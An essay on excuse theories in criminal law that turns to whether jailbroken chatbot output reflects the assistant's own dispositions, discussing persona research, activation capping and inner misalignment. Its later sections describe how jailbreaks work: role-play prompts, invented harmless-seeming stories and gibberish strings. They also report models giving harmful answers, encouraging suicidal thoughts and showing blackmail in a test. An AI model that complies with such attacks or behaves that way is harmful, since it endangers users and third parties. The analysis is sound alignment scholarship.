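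Gardner's main example, loosely based on a real case from Northern Ireland, is a young soldier at a checkpoint in a troubled border area. Intelligence officers have warned him that terrorists may attack that day. When a driver reaches for her car documents, he thinks she is going for a gun and kills her with one panicked shot. Gardner assumes that the killing was wrong and asks what standard of level-headedness should decide whether the soldier has an excuse.

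Gardner rejects the argument that the soldier is young and new to the job, and that we therefore can't ask for more calm than he was capable of. He is baffled by the idea that someone who isn't courageous might still have the capacity to act courageously at that very moment. Such a person may later become braver, or may surprise everyone once, but right now he lacks both the courage and the capacity. If this is true of level-headedness too, then asking whether the soldier was as calm as he could be is the same as asking whether he was as calm as he was, and everyone passes that test.

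An opponent might answer that staying calm, unlike being brave, takes will-power, and that the soldier had a limited amount of it. Gardner then asks why we shouldn't expect him to have more. "I've always had weak will-power" is no more an excuse than "I've always been a bit of a panicker".

Gardner derives the standard from a person's role. A soldier should be calmer than most people because soldiers' work involves coping with threats, and a soldier who tends to panic is unfit for it. Gardner accepts a somewhat lower standard for a new recruit than for a sergeant because a soldier's role changes with rank and training, not because of what the particular recruit can manage. Likewise, a mountaineer who cuts the rope to save himself must meet the standard of dependability for mountaineers.

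Most crimes apply to people whatever their job. For these crimes, Gardner thinks the relevant role is that of a human being. There is no exact answer to how brave a human being ought to be, so the law of duress can set one of several defensible standards, and people then know what they may demand of each other.

Gardner also thinks his theory respects the people it judges. When he wrote, English law let a woman who had killed her violent partner plead either provocation or diminished responsibility, and both reduced murder to manslaughter. A woman who pleads provocation claims that her reaction made sense and met the proper standard. If she pleads diminished responsibility, she claims that it made no sense and that something was wrong with her. Lawyers often treated the two pleas as interchangeable, but Gardner believes anyone with self-respect would rather plead provocation.

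The theory is much less lenient toward people who can't meet the standard. Suppose the army conscripted the soldier against his will and no amount of training would have made him calm. Gardner says that his act still reflects badly on him, because reflecting badly on him just means showing that he is unfit for his role. This seems to be a definition rather than a reason to blame him, since we can agree that he is a bad soldier and still wonder whether he deserves blame. *The Filtering Role of Crisis* argues more generally that theories of this kind neglect human frailty, and that people sometimes have an excuse simply because the state cannot reasonably demand better of them.

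Another worry is that excuses collapse into justifications. According to *Excuse, justification and collapse*, this worry is especially pressing for theories like Gardner's, on which an excuse appeals to a lower standard than a justification does. If the soldier did all that we could properly expect of a soldier, it is not obvious why we should still say he ought to have acted differently.

### The choice theory

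In *Choice, Character, and Excuse*, Moore states the general idea of the choice theory: we are responsible for the wrongs we freely choose to do and not for those we lacked the freedom to avoid. The theory makes no use of character. Hart's version, which Finkelstein calls the authoritative one, requires that the people we punish had the normal physical and mental capacities for obeying the law and a "fair opportunity" to use them.

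Hart gives his reasons in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, where he compares crimes with wills, contracts and marriages. A court may set aside a contract if one party signed it by mistake, under threat or while insane, because the contract doesn't represent what that person really chose. Much the same conditions excuse people in criminal law, and Hart thinks the explanation is similar. Under the law, people can know the penalties for certain acts in advance and choose for themselves whether to commit them.

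Hart imagines a criminal law without excuses to show why they matter. I can roughly estimate whether I will ever choose to hit someone, because I know something about my character and the temptations I am likely to meet, but I can't estimate how often I will bump into people by accident. If accidents counted as crimes, I could no longer predict whether I would go to prison, and my choices would have less influence on what happened to me. I might also be punished for something that had never given me any satisfaction.

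This argument doesn't depend on the offender being a bad person or the act being morally wrong. Hart criticises Jerome Hall, an American scholar who held that criminal liability requires moral fault. Many offences exist only to carry out an economic scheme, such as a state monopoly of road transport. People disagree about whether breaking such a law is immoral, but Hart thinks it fair to punish someone who breaks it voluntarily. A character theorist who looks for a vice in every criminal faces the same objection as Hall. Brandt avoids it by letting the legal system decide what counts as a defect.

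The choice theory easily handles cases in which good people do wrong. The honest man who stole a purse had the capacity and the opportunity to leave it alone, so he is to blame. The cowardly driver has the same excuse as a brave one if the gun took away his fair opportunity to refuse.

Duress is nevertheless a problem for choice theory. Choice theorists often say that a threat impairs control, and the Model Penal Code asks whether a person of reasonable firmness "would have been unable to resist". Finkelstein doubts that threats impair control in this way. A man who robs a bank because a gang will otherwise kill his family acts intentionally and for a reason he understands. He is as much in control of himself as someone who fights off an attacker, and nobody thinks self-defence is involuntary.

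Finkelstein makes the same point about provocation. A father who unexpectedly meets his daughter's rapist and attacks him may have a partial defence, but a father who attacks his daughter's fiancé for breaking off the engagement has none, even if he is just as furious. If loss of control explained the defence, both fathers should have it. The law seems instead to judge whether the anger was reasonable.

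Hart's second condition gives a better answer than his first. The bank robber could control himself, but he had no fair opportunity to obey the law, because he would have lost his family if he had obeyed it. But we still have to decide which losses make an opportunity unfair. A scratched car would not, and the natural explanation is that we can expect people to put up with one. The choice theory therefore needs a standard much like Gardner's.

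Gardner and Hart still disagree about people who can't meet the standard. Hart thinks the law must take account of a person's actual capacities because people should be able to use the law to guide their conduct. Gardner accepts this for the definitions of crimes but not for excuses, which aren't meant to guide anyone. A man loses the defence of duress if he gives in to a threat partly because he expects the defence to protect him, since fear was not his only reason. So a coward who can't use the rule as a guide is no worse off than anyone else. This answers Hart's argument about guidance, but not his other concern that it is unfair to punish people who had no real chance of avoiding punishment.

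Finkelstein goes further than most critics and argues that people are more responsible for acts that are out of character than for acts that are in character, the reverse of what the character theory holds. Dispositions work half automatically. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking, and a generous person gives without debating whether to. Acting against a disposition takes thought and effort, so the agent chooses such an act more fully. Finkelstein accepts the odd consequence that a miser deserves little criticism for each stingy act, though he may deserve criticism for being a miser.

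Most people will find that hard to accept about a habitual bully. People also don't always think hard before they act out of character. The professor who snapped at his assistant after a journal rejected his paper did so in a moment of temper, and the person with the coffee probably did too. Finkelstein's argument works best for people who deliberate and then do something quite unlike them, and few excuses involve such people. Her own explanation of duress doesn't rely on this argument. She thinks duress excuses because the act comes from a disposition, such as protecting oneself and one's family, that leaves everyone better off if people generally have it.

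### Tadros's revision

Tadros rebuilt the character theory with such objections in mind. *Criminal Responsibility* (2005) bases responsibility on the relation between what a person did and his character. For Tadros, character helps to determine both which acts a person is responsible for and what kind of fault he has in doing them. Someone who kicks during a seizure is presumably not responsible for the kick. Someone who treads on a stranger's foot because he wasn't looking is responsible for it, but his fault is different from that of someone who stamps on the foot.

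In an earlier article, *The Characters of Excuse* (2001), Tadros considered people who lack the capacity to do what the law requires. Gardner holds that such an incapacity can't excuse anyone, because it is a way of being unfit. *The Filtering Role of Crisis* reports Tadros's answer and agrees with it. An incapacity can reflect badly on a person and still excuse him, as long as he doesn't show some other vice in giving way. A very timid man who yields to a threat may have both a defect and an excuse, provided he didn't yield out of, say, greed or indifference to the victim.

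In the case of Hegarty, the defendant was charged with robbery and possessing a firearm, and claimed duress on the ground that someone had threatened his family with violence. He wanted to call medical evidence that he was emotionally unstable and in a "grossly elevated neurotic state". He had already relied on these conditions to establish diminished responsibility for killing his wife. The judge refused to hear the evidence, and the Court of Appeal agreed, because the test for duress was how a sober person of reasonable firmness would have responded. Gardner's theory supports that decision. But the evidence was relevant on Tadros's principle, since the condition might have impaired Hegarty's capacity to resist without showing that he cared too little about the people he robbed.

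If Tadros's principle is right, an excuse may also depend partly on whether people can change their traits. Gardner agrees that everyone can learn new virtues over time, but he denies that an excuse depends on this. A security guard who has known for years that he panics, and who has turned down every offer of training, seems to show a second fault when he panics, because he has been careless about the people he is paid to protect. A guard who discovers his weakness during a robbery has had no chance to correct it. The first guard has a weaker claim to an excuse even if both were equally unable to stay calm.

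Tadros doubts that all excuses have the same rationale. *The Power of Excuses* quotes him as writing that "there is probably no general theory of excuses" and that it is more useful to study particular kinds. Duff finds similar variety in ordinary excuses. If someone pushes me into your vase and it breaks, my excuse shows that I did nothing wrong. If I break it because of a threat that nobody could fairly expect me to resist, I may have done something seriously wrong, and my excuse only removes the blame. Some excuses stop people from drawing conclusions about my character, while others have little to do with it. Duff concludes that it is hard to give a substantial account that covers them all.

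*The Power of Excuses* tries to do so anyway. It proposes that every excuse shows that the wrong didn't come from the lack of a morally adequate intention about what to do at that moment. Such an intention differs from a desire. If you see me out running, you can infer that I don't currently intend to keep working on my paper, but I may still badly want to. Similarly, a person who does wrong usually lacks a good intention at the time, and an excuse shows that this case is different. This would also explain why the friend's general discretion doesn't excuse her, since we can't infer from it what she intended when she told the secret.

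Tadros's version avoids the objection about the coward because it allows a person to have both a bad trait and an excuse. Gardner's claim that acts help to make up character is also less of a problem for it, because Tadros needs some relation between act and character, but the act need not be evidence of the character.

The honest man who steals a purse is still a difficulty for Tadros, who can blame him only if a single theft can be related to his character in the right way without being typical of him. Gardner's argument offers one way this could be so, since even a first dishonest act is the start of a dishonest record. Sendor's objection also becomes weaker if a jury can establish the relation from the act and the intention behind it, but it would still apply if the jury had to investigate the defendant's character separately. The drawback of the revision is that it provides no single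 test for whether a new kind of excuse is good.

### The bank clerk under four theories

The bank clerk opens the safe at gunpoint, although it holds the addresses of two witnesses the robber intends to kill. All four theories can excuse the clerk, but for different reasons.

A Humean asks what opening the safe shows about the clerk. It shows nothing about his honesty, as Fletcher says of a bank teller in the same position. Because of the witnesses, the Humean also asks how much the clerk cares about other people's lives. But most decent people would probably open the safe too, so the act doesn't show that he cares less than they do.

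Gardner asks whether the clerk was as brave as he should have been. In a later essay, Gardner writes that duress excuses people only to the extent that they acted in reasonable fear, and it is reasonable to fear a loaded gun. A choice theorist such as Hart would excuse the clerk because he had no fair opportunity to refuse, even though he knew what he was doing and could control his hands. The clerk's courage and honesty don't matter on this view. Tadros could excuse him because the act reveals no vice, or because terror impaired his capacity to do what he should.

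The verdicts differ if the robber has no gun and only threatens to punch the clerk. Suppose most clerks would refuse, but this one has a lifelong terror of violence and opens the safe. On the Humean theory, his act is good evidence of timidity, so he has no excuse if timidity is a defect. Gardner also denies him an excuse, because he fell short of the standard. Hart's answer depends on whether the terror left him with normal capacities. Tadros can excuse him even if his timidity reflects badly on him, unless he also showed some other vice, such as not caring what happened to the witnesses.

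Suppose the clerk who gives in to the punch has been brave all his life. He seems to have an excuse under Lacey's version of the Humean theory, because the act was out of character. Gardner would blame him and perhaps recommend mercy. A choice theorist would blame him too, unless he panicked so badly that he couldn't control what he did.

The clerk's job can also make a difference. If he is really a police officer whom the bank brought in to guard the witnesses' addresses, Gardner will expect more courage from him, even at gunpoint. A Humean will think worse of him only if officers give in less often than clerks, so that his giving in reveals more about his character. On the choice theory, his being an officer matters only if it changes what counts as a fair opportunity, for instance because he accepted the risk when he took the job.

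Finally, imagine a corrupt clerk who had planned to sell the addresses to the robber's gang that evening. When the gun appears, he isn't frightened but glad, because nobody will suspect him now, and he opens the safe. To a witness in the queue, he looks exactly like the honest clerk. Gardner would deny him an excuse because he didn't act from fear, and Hart could say that the gun didn't take away any opportunity he wanted to use. Tadros can point to the greed behind what he did. But if an excuse is only a fact that stops us from inferring a bad trait, as Bayles held, the corrupt clerk has an excuse until somebody discovers his plan.

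## The case that jailbroken output is not the assistant's own conduct

The bank clerk would need no excuse if somebody else had put on his uniform and opened the safe. Some writers on AI defend chatbots in a similar way, arguing that a language model can produce many characters, that the helpful assistant is only one of them, and that a jailbreak often works by getting the model to produce a different one. If so, the harmful answer is poor evidence of how the assistant is disposed to behave.

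Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) gave an early version of this view in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They compared a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre, who makes up a part as the scene goes on. A chatbot asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions doesn't settle on one. If the user gives up and asks for the answer several times, the chatbot may name different objects, all consistent with its earlier replies. Shanahan and colleagues thought a chatbot's character was unsettled in the same way. They accepted that jailbreaks show the network can produce nasty characters, but they denied that anything with an agenda of its own was playing those characters, and wrote that it is "role-play all the way down".

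They were writing mainly about base models. Post-training establishes one character, the Assistant, much more firmly, and Marks and colleagues built their theory around that character.

### The persona selection model

In the persona selection model, a persona is any character that a network can simulate. Its central claim is that the traits of one persona, the Assistant, largely explain how the finished product behaves. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. They think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and values to the network, but we can attribute them to the Assistant, just as we can say what a fictional character like Emma Woodhouse wants.

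The theory also predicts that training a model on a reply to a prompt will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and stated that the United States has 38 states. In another, researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German, without showing it any German replies. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German.

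Evidence also comes from inside the networks, where researchers have found patterns of activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. If researchers artificially add a pattern that is active when a network reads about sycophantic people, the Assistant becomes sycophantic. Most such patterns remain after post-training, and in one study fewer than 1 percent of the patterns in a post-trained model were new. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may make their theory look better than it is, because patterns left over from pre-training may be easier to recognise than new ones.

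In the discussion below the post by Marks and colleagues, a critic objected that the theory could have explained most of the evidence however it had turned out. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious about unrelated things, an effect called emergent misalignment. The theory explains this on the grounds that people who sabotage code tend to be malicious. But most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the theory could also have explained a model that stayed friendly. One of the post's authors replied that the code in the experiment looked deliberately bad, and that nobody could have counted a failure of the bird experiment as support for the theory. The critic admitted that the bird experiment was a harder case but still wanted predictions made in advance. That demand is fair because people can disagree about which character a piece of text suggests.

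### Whether anything acts behind the Assistant

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for everything an AI assistant does. On one extreme view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.

Between these extremes, the network might contain a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to activate. If a developer trains a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, the model could learn to lie about them, or it could learn to switch to a persona whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever they come up. In the second case, no persona would be lying, but the product as a whole would mislead its users.

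One experiment counts against the purest operating-system view. Researchers wrote a user message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability problem if a coin landed heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it landed tails. They cut the message off just before the result and had the network complete it. The network wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent, even though it was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's. Across many variants, the base model typically gave about even odds. Marks and colleagues think the network may have acquired preferences like the Assistant's, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes.

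Others expect the theory to become less useful. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that it is an incomplete account of how AI systems behave now and will behave in future. A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues expected heavy reinforcement learning to break down the distinction between the Assistant and the network. If that happened, blaming another character would no longer excuse the Assistant, because the Assistant would not be separate from the network.

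### Three ways to get harm from a good Assistant

A jailbreak can replace the Assistant with another character. A prompt may tell the model to play a character who has no objection to the request, or a long conversation may draw the model into one. A person in the matching position would say "that wasn't me", which is a denial rather than an excuse, because someone who didn't do the act has nothing to be excused for.

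A user can also deceive the Assistant by inventing circumstances in which helping would be harmless or even kind. The Assistant usually can't check the story and acts reasonably on it, so its excuse is mistake. In a 2026 forum debate under the post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, one participant called such an Assistant a sucker but insisted that "It's still aligned, it's just been conned." They added that a moral argument can only work on a model that has absorbed some morality, so the success of these prompts is evidence of good values.

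The difficulty with this plea is that the stories are often absurd, and a mistake usually excuses fully only if it was reasonable. The participant who offered the plea conceded that almost no human would believe some of them. But unlike a hunter who cares so little about others' safety that he fires at any rustling bush, a credulous Assistant may care as much as it should and be bad at spotting liars. Similarly, a trainee pharmacist who believes every caller who claims to be a doctor isn't callous, though she shouldn't be trusted to handle those calls.

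Others in the debate doubted that many jailbreaks work by deception. They pointed out that models often seem to recognise a request as harmful while complying with it. Nobody in the debate had figures for how common each kind of jailbreak is.

Finally, some successful inputs are near-gibberish strings that researchers find by automated search. Marks and colleagues doubt that the network predicts the Assistant will be more helpful to people who type nonsense. They think these strings exploit faults in the network, so that it still portrays the Assistant, but badly. They compare this to changing a character's behavior by intoxicating the story's author.

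The matching human excuse is impairment, and the closest case is someone whose drink a stranger has spiked. If the network is like an author and the Assistant is like a character, the author is the one who is drunk. When a drunken novelist has a gentle country doctor commit a murder, readers think worse of the novelist, not the doctor. The Assistant's excuse is therefore close to "that wasn't me", while the network's is impairment. Some odd inputs stop the model from playing the Assistant at all, and it produces something like a page of its training data or a stretch of computer code, which is more like a seizure than drunkenness.

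A harmful answer may read the same however the user obtained it, so researchers have looked at what happens inside the network to find out whether the Assistant was still present.

### The Assistant Axis

As a network processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can treat as positions in a space. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used activations to measure how far a model is from its usual character. They tested three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) on 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five prompts for each role. The researchers averaged its activations over the answers in which it actually played the role, and separately over its ordinary answers.

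Just 4 to 19 directions explained 70 percent of the variation among the roles. In all three models, the most important direction had fantastical characters at one end and roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other, with the default Assistant near the reviewers and consultants. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average position minus the average position of the roles. A model's position along this axis indicates how much like the Assistant it currently is.

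They tested the axis on 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with an instruction to play a character likely to answer it. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3 and 88.5 percent of these prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when given only the question. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the Assistant's end, harmful answers became significantly rarer. The models usually still discussed the topic but gave harmless advice.

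In another test, a model played a role in its first reply and then received a harmful question. The further its first reply lay from the Assistant, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. First replies at the Assistant's end very rarely led to harmful answers. But distance alone doesn't make a character bad. Demons gave more harmful answers than angels, although both lie about equally far from the Assistant.

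Models also moved away from the Assistant when nobody was attacking them. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions of whether AI is conscious. In one conversation with a distressed user, Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

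The researchers could prevent much of this by setting a floor under the model's position on the axis, a method they call activation capping. If *h* is the activation, *v* the direction of the axis and *τ* the floor, they replace *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0).

Here ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far *h* lies along the axis. If this value is above the floor, the second term is zero and *h* doesn't change. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of *v* to raise it to the floor. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers to the role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. With capping, Llama also identified the distressed user's messages as signs of serious trouble.

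This is the best evidence for the plea "that wasn't me", because the researchers changed how Assistant-like the model was and the harm decreased. But a 60 percent reduction from even the lowest of those success rates would leave about a quarter of the jailbreaks working. The axis may miss part of the Assistant's character. Lu and colleagues think it probably does, since a single straight line can represent a character only crudely. The other possibility is that the Assistant itself sometimes complies.

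None of the three models was among the most advanced. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied 23 frontier models from 10 organisations and found that many drifted during long coding sessions, a kind of work where Lu and colleagues had seen little drift. But the sessions were much longer, and the changes were mainly in the models' tone and how they described themselves. These changes don't show that the models became more willing to do harm.

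It is also unclear whether a role replaces the Assistant or the Assistant is still there, playing the role. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that a role adds an "immersive state" and some material of its own to the Assistant, and that the Assistant can return while the role continues. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a model playing a distinctive role still uses the Assistant as its standard when it judges which text is its own. Both findings favour the second view, and if the Assistant is playing the role, jailbroken output can't be excused as someone else's conduct.

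### Whether a role changes what the model represents as true

A model playing Charles Darwin will assert that light travels through an invisible ether. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether the model also comes to represent such claims as true. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to distinguish 800 true statements from 800 false ones by the activations they produce in the model. They scaled its scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

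The researchers used 15 personas, ten historical figures and five typical people of a period. For each persona, they wrote 120 false claims the person would have believed and 120 on the same topics that the person would have rejected. They induced the personas in several ways, including prompts, further training on 300 answers in character, and a longer procedure designed to instil a whole character. For comparison, they tested models with emergent misalignment.

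Prompting made Llama 3.3 70B adopt the persona's identity every time but changed its representation of truth very little. Training on answers in character moved the persona's false beliefs only 5% of the way from false to true, and the longer character training moved them 12%. In the model with emergent misalignment, falsehoods about historical atrocities moved 28% of the way.

The researchers also wrote a false claim into the model's side of the conversation and asked whether it was sure. The model trained on answers in character stood by the persona's false beliefs 14 percent of the time, and it often backed down while staying in character. The model given the longer character training stood by them 62 percent of the time, and the misaligned model did so 56 percent of the time.

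Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may measure how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true. The probe's scores only weakly predicted which claims a model would defend. Models defended about 7 percent of claims with low scores and 27 percent of those with high scores.

If the result holds for jailbreaks, it both supports and weakens this case. A model that plays an extremist because a prompt told it to probably hasn't acquired the extremist's beliefs, so what it asserts in the role is poor evidence of what it otherwise represents as true. But the model also resembles an actor who knows that he is acting. Playing a role excuses an actor who pretends to poison someone, but it doesn't excuse him if he reads out a real recipe for poison to an audience that wants one. Sturgeon and colleagues used historical figures and didn't test roles that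 users choose to get harmful instructions, so applying their result to jailbreaks remains an inference.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found bigger changes. They replayed conversations to Gemma 3 27B as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it ends by describing itself as a god. By the end, their probe classified false answers to questions about the conversation's topic as true and true ones as false, while its classification of basic science facts stayed roughly the same. They had trained the probe to stay accurate even when a prompt told the model to reverse its answers, so it wasn't simply tracking which answer the model had been told to give. A science-fiction story had a much weaker effect than a conversation.

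The two studies used different models and tests, but their findings are compatible if a conversation can take a model deeper into a character than a single instruction does. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, separate shallow roles from deeper personas for a similar reason. They cite experiments in which the Assistant refused harmful requests while playing the villain Voldemort, but a model that researchers had turned into Voldemort more thoroughly did not. The excuse "that wasn't me" is more convincing for the second model than for an Assistant playing a role.

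### An honest clerk and an insecure bank

In the forum debate, the defender of the Assistant argued that only agents can be aligned or misaligned, and that the agents are a language model's personas. On this view, asking whether the whole model is aligned is like asking whether the human race is left-handed.

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues that jailbreaks show that models haven't absorbed the values their developers intended. Its author accepted that personas are more like agents than the network is, but replied that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe. People who expect alignment to be easy must believe both that developers can easily train a well-behaved persona and that they can easily make it dominant, even against realistic attacks. The author considered jailbreaks strong evidence against the second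 belief. Some jailbreaks work without replacing the persona, so the author considered them evidence against the first belief too, though weaker.

The defender agreed that current Assistants are too easy to displace and cited activation capping as progress. Lu and colleagues also conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant, and recommend that developers work on keeping the Assistant in place as well as giving it a good character.

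The reply is right about safety. If a bank's honest clerk will give up his chair to anyone in a uniform, the bank's safe is still insecure, and customers can reasonably complain to the bank without accusing the clerk of theft. But the reply doesn't settle whose disposition the jailbreak has exposed.

### Weights, persona or conversation

Beckmann and Butlin ask a closely related question about what we should count as a mind if language models have minds at all. The candidates include the model, which is the same in every conversation, and the model as it runs in one conversation. They add two of their own: the stretch of a conversation during which one persona is active, and the set of mechanisms that operates whenever that persona is active in any conversation. They consider all of these serious candidates except the model itself, which behaves too differently across conversations to have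 one coherent set of beliefs and desires.

A disposition needs less coherence than a mind, so the weights can have dispositions even if they can't have a mind. If they do, every successful jailbreak is evidence about the weights, whether it replaced the Assistant, deceived it or corrupted its performance. The evidence concerns only input of this kind, but a developer may serve the same weights to millions of people, and anyone who sends the same input will probably get a similar result.

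If the disposition belongs to a persona, what a jailbreak reveals depends on how it works. A jailbreak that replaces the Assistant with another persona is evidence about that persona, while one that deceives the Assistant is evidence that the Assistant is gullible. The readiness to switch personas belongs to neither persona, but to something like a router, if the network has one, so a developer who examined only the Assistant's values would miss it.

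If the disposition belongs to the model as it runs in a single conversation, the plea "that wasn't me" fails, because the model that was helpful at the start of the conversation is the same one that was harmful at the end. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but most people think he was the same man with a changed personality. On this view, the Assistant's defender can say only that the Assistant was not itself when it produced the harmful output.

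Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on how a persona lasts through a conversation. They took a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as a conscious being, and asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then left the text unchanged but shifted the stored activations from the model's own earlier replies by about 15 percent towards the Assistant. When they asked again, the model called itself a language model all ten times. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that the network gets its current persona partly from its own earlier states.

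Hume thought we can blame someone for an act only if it comes from something lasting. A jailbroken model's activations seem to vanish when the conversation closes, but anyone can rebuild them almost exactly, along with whatever persona they carried, by giving the same transcript to the same weights.

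## The case that jailbroken output exposes weak values

If a model keeps giving the same harmful answer to the same transcript, something lasting in its weights must help to explain it. Some writers think training has given the model only a weak commitment to avoiding harm. Suppose a stranger phones the bank clerk and uses a story to persuade him to read out the witnesses' addresses. Nobody has threatened him, and he admits afterwards that he knew he shouldn't do it. Most people would conclude that he never cared enough about the witnesses' safety.

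### The argument from inner misalignment

The forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues against alignment by default, the optimistic view that a capable model should absorb human values fairly easily. Optimists point out that models already reason well about moral questions and that human values appear throughout their training text. The post replies that if this is right, developers should have little trouble teaching a model not to help people cause obvious, serious harm. The rule is simple, developers reinforce it heavily, and they have strong commercial and regulatory reasons to get it right. But users have kept finding jailbreaks, often within days of a model's release.

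The post's diagnosis is inner misalignment, in which developers reward the right behaviour but the model learns something else that happens to produce the same behaviour during training. In outer misalignment, by contrast, developers reward the wrong behaviour. For example, a new barman whose manager tells him off whenever he serves a teenager may learn not to serve anyone under age, or he may learn to refuse only customers in school uniform. The manager won't see any difference until the school holidays, when teenagers come in without their uniforms.

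The argument's premises are that the model knows the request is harmful, that its training clearly opposed answering such requests, and that its refusals still fail on unfamiliar input. The post covers only blatant cases, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent.

Whether a model knows that a request is harmful depends partly on what happens inside it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a small experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions it was given. When researchers added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about chance level. They traced the drop to an interaction between patterns of activity that detect harm and a single pattern associated with refusal. When they suppressed the refusal pattern, accuracy rose to 93 percent.

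This model detects harm and refuses in separate steps, so it could detect harm without refusing. That makes the premise more plausible. But the researchers intervened directly in the network, and a jailbreak might work differently, for instance by stopping the model from detecting the harm.

The premise that no human rater ever marked instructions for a nerve agent as a good answer is surely true, but training can pass on behaviour that nobody rewarded. Developers often train a model on answers from another model, the teacher, and an obvious precaution is to remove the bad answers first. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that this often works surprisingly badly. They studied three unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including a tendency to blackmail someone in a highly contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, removing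 the teacher's answers didn't remove the blackmail, but replacing them with a different teacher's answers did. They don't yet know which features of the data transmit such traits.

Training also rewards models for doing what users ask. The rewards all favour refusing a blunt request for a nerve agent, but some of what the model has learned favours helping when the same request resembles part of a legitimate job, so the lesson is less clear than the post assumes.

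People disagree about why refusals fail on unfamiliar input, though few dispute that they do. One commenter on the post observed that a carefully tuned jailbreak usually becomes much less effective when paraphrased. A paraphrase should still work if the original prompt uncovered a bad value the model already had, or if it gave a well-meaning Assistant a moral reason to help. The observation better fits the post's own explanation, that the model has learned to respond to rough signs of a harmful request and small changes in wording determine whether it detects them.

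### Being fooled and being badly disposed

Another participant objected that an agent can have good values and still be fooled. In the novel *Ender's Game*, a boy destroys an alien planet because the adults in charge have convinced him that the battle is a simulation. Someone replied that we would call a person unethical if others talked him into a murder without threats or rewards and he fully understood how bad it was.

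Both comparisons are sound, but the murderer knows what he is doing and the boy doesn't. The objection therefore amounts to the claim that, in some jailbreaks, the model doesn't know the request is harmful.

Whether a model refuses a request depends on how harmful the request appears and how much weight training has given to avoiding harm relative to helping. A user who disguises the harm may succeed even if that weighting is right. A jailbreak exposes weak values only when the harm is obvious and the model helps anyway, because the model is then giving too little weight to avoiding harm.

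The post also considers whether jailbreaks reveal poor robustness rather than misalignment. For example, an image classifier that mistakes a slightly altered photograph of a bus for an ostrich doesn't have bad values. The post replies that models seem to know the rule and break it anyway, so this reply also depends on the premise that models know the rule.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that a model is badly disposed in general. One participant thought it more accurate to say that jailbreaks show that alignment is imperfect, which leaves open how badly a model behaves and in what contexts. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current models "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones. The post that makes the jailbreak argument is compatible with his view, since it disputes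 the claim that alignment is easy. It adds that if developers finally stopped jailbreaks after years of trial and error, that would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy.

### Millière on conflicting norms

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) explains more fully why refusals fail. Developers generally train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms can conflict. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to help him find a former tenant's new address. He may want to return her deposit or to harass her. Helping him could cause harm, and refusing could be needlessly unhelpful.

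Millière argues that the most effective and persistent attacks exploit conflicts between a model's tendency to help, which developers deliberately trained, and its tendency to avoid harm. These attacks either make refusing seem to have bad consequences or make the norm against harm seem irrelevant to the situation.

People often face conflicts between norms. Millière uses a distinction from the philosopher W. D. Ross between a prima facie duty, which counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed, and what a person ought to do all things considered. If I have promised to meet a friend and can prevent a serious accident on the way, I should break the promise. I still have a prima facie duty to keep it, but preventing the accident matters more.

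According to the psychological theories Millière draws on, people often react to a conflict quickly and intuitively. They can then deliberate, notice that two norms conflict, and override their first reaction. Deliberation often fails when people are rushed, overloaded or upset, which is why fraudsters tend to invent emergencies. But a bank clerk with some training can stop and ask what would happen if he refused, whether there is a safer way to help, and what the bank's rules require.

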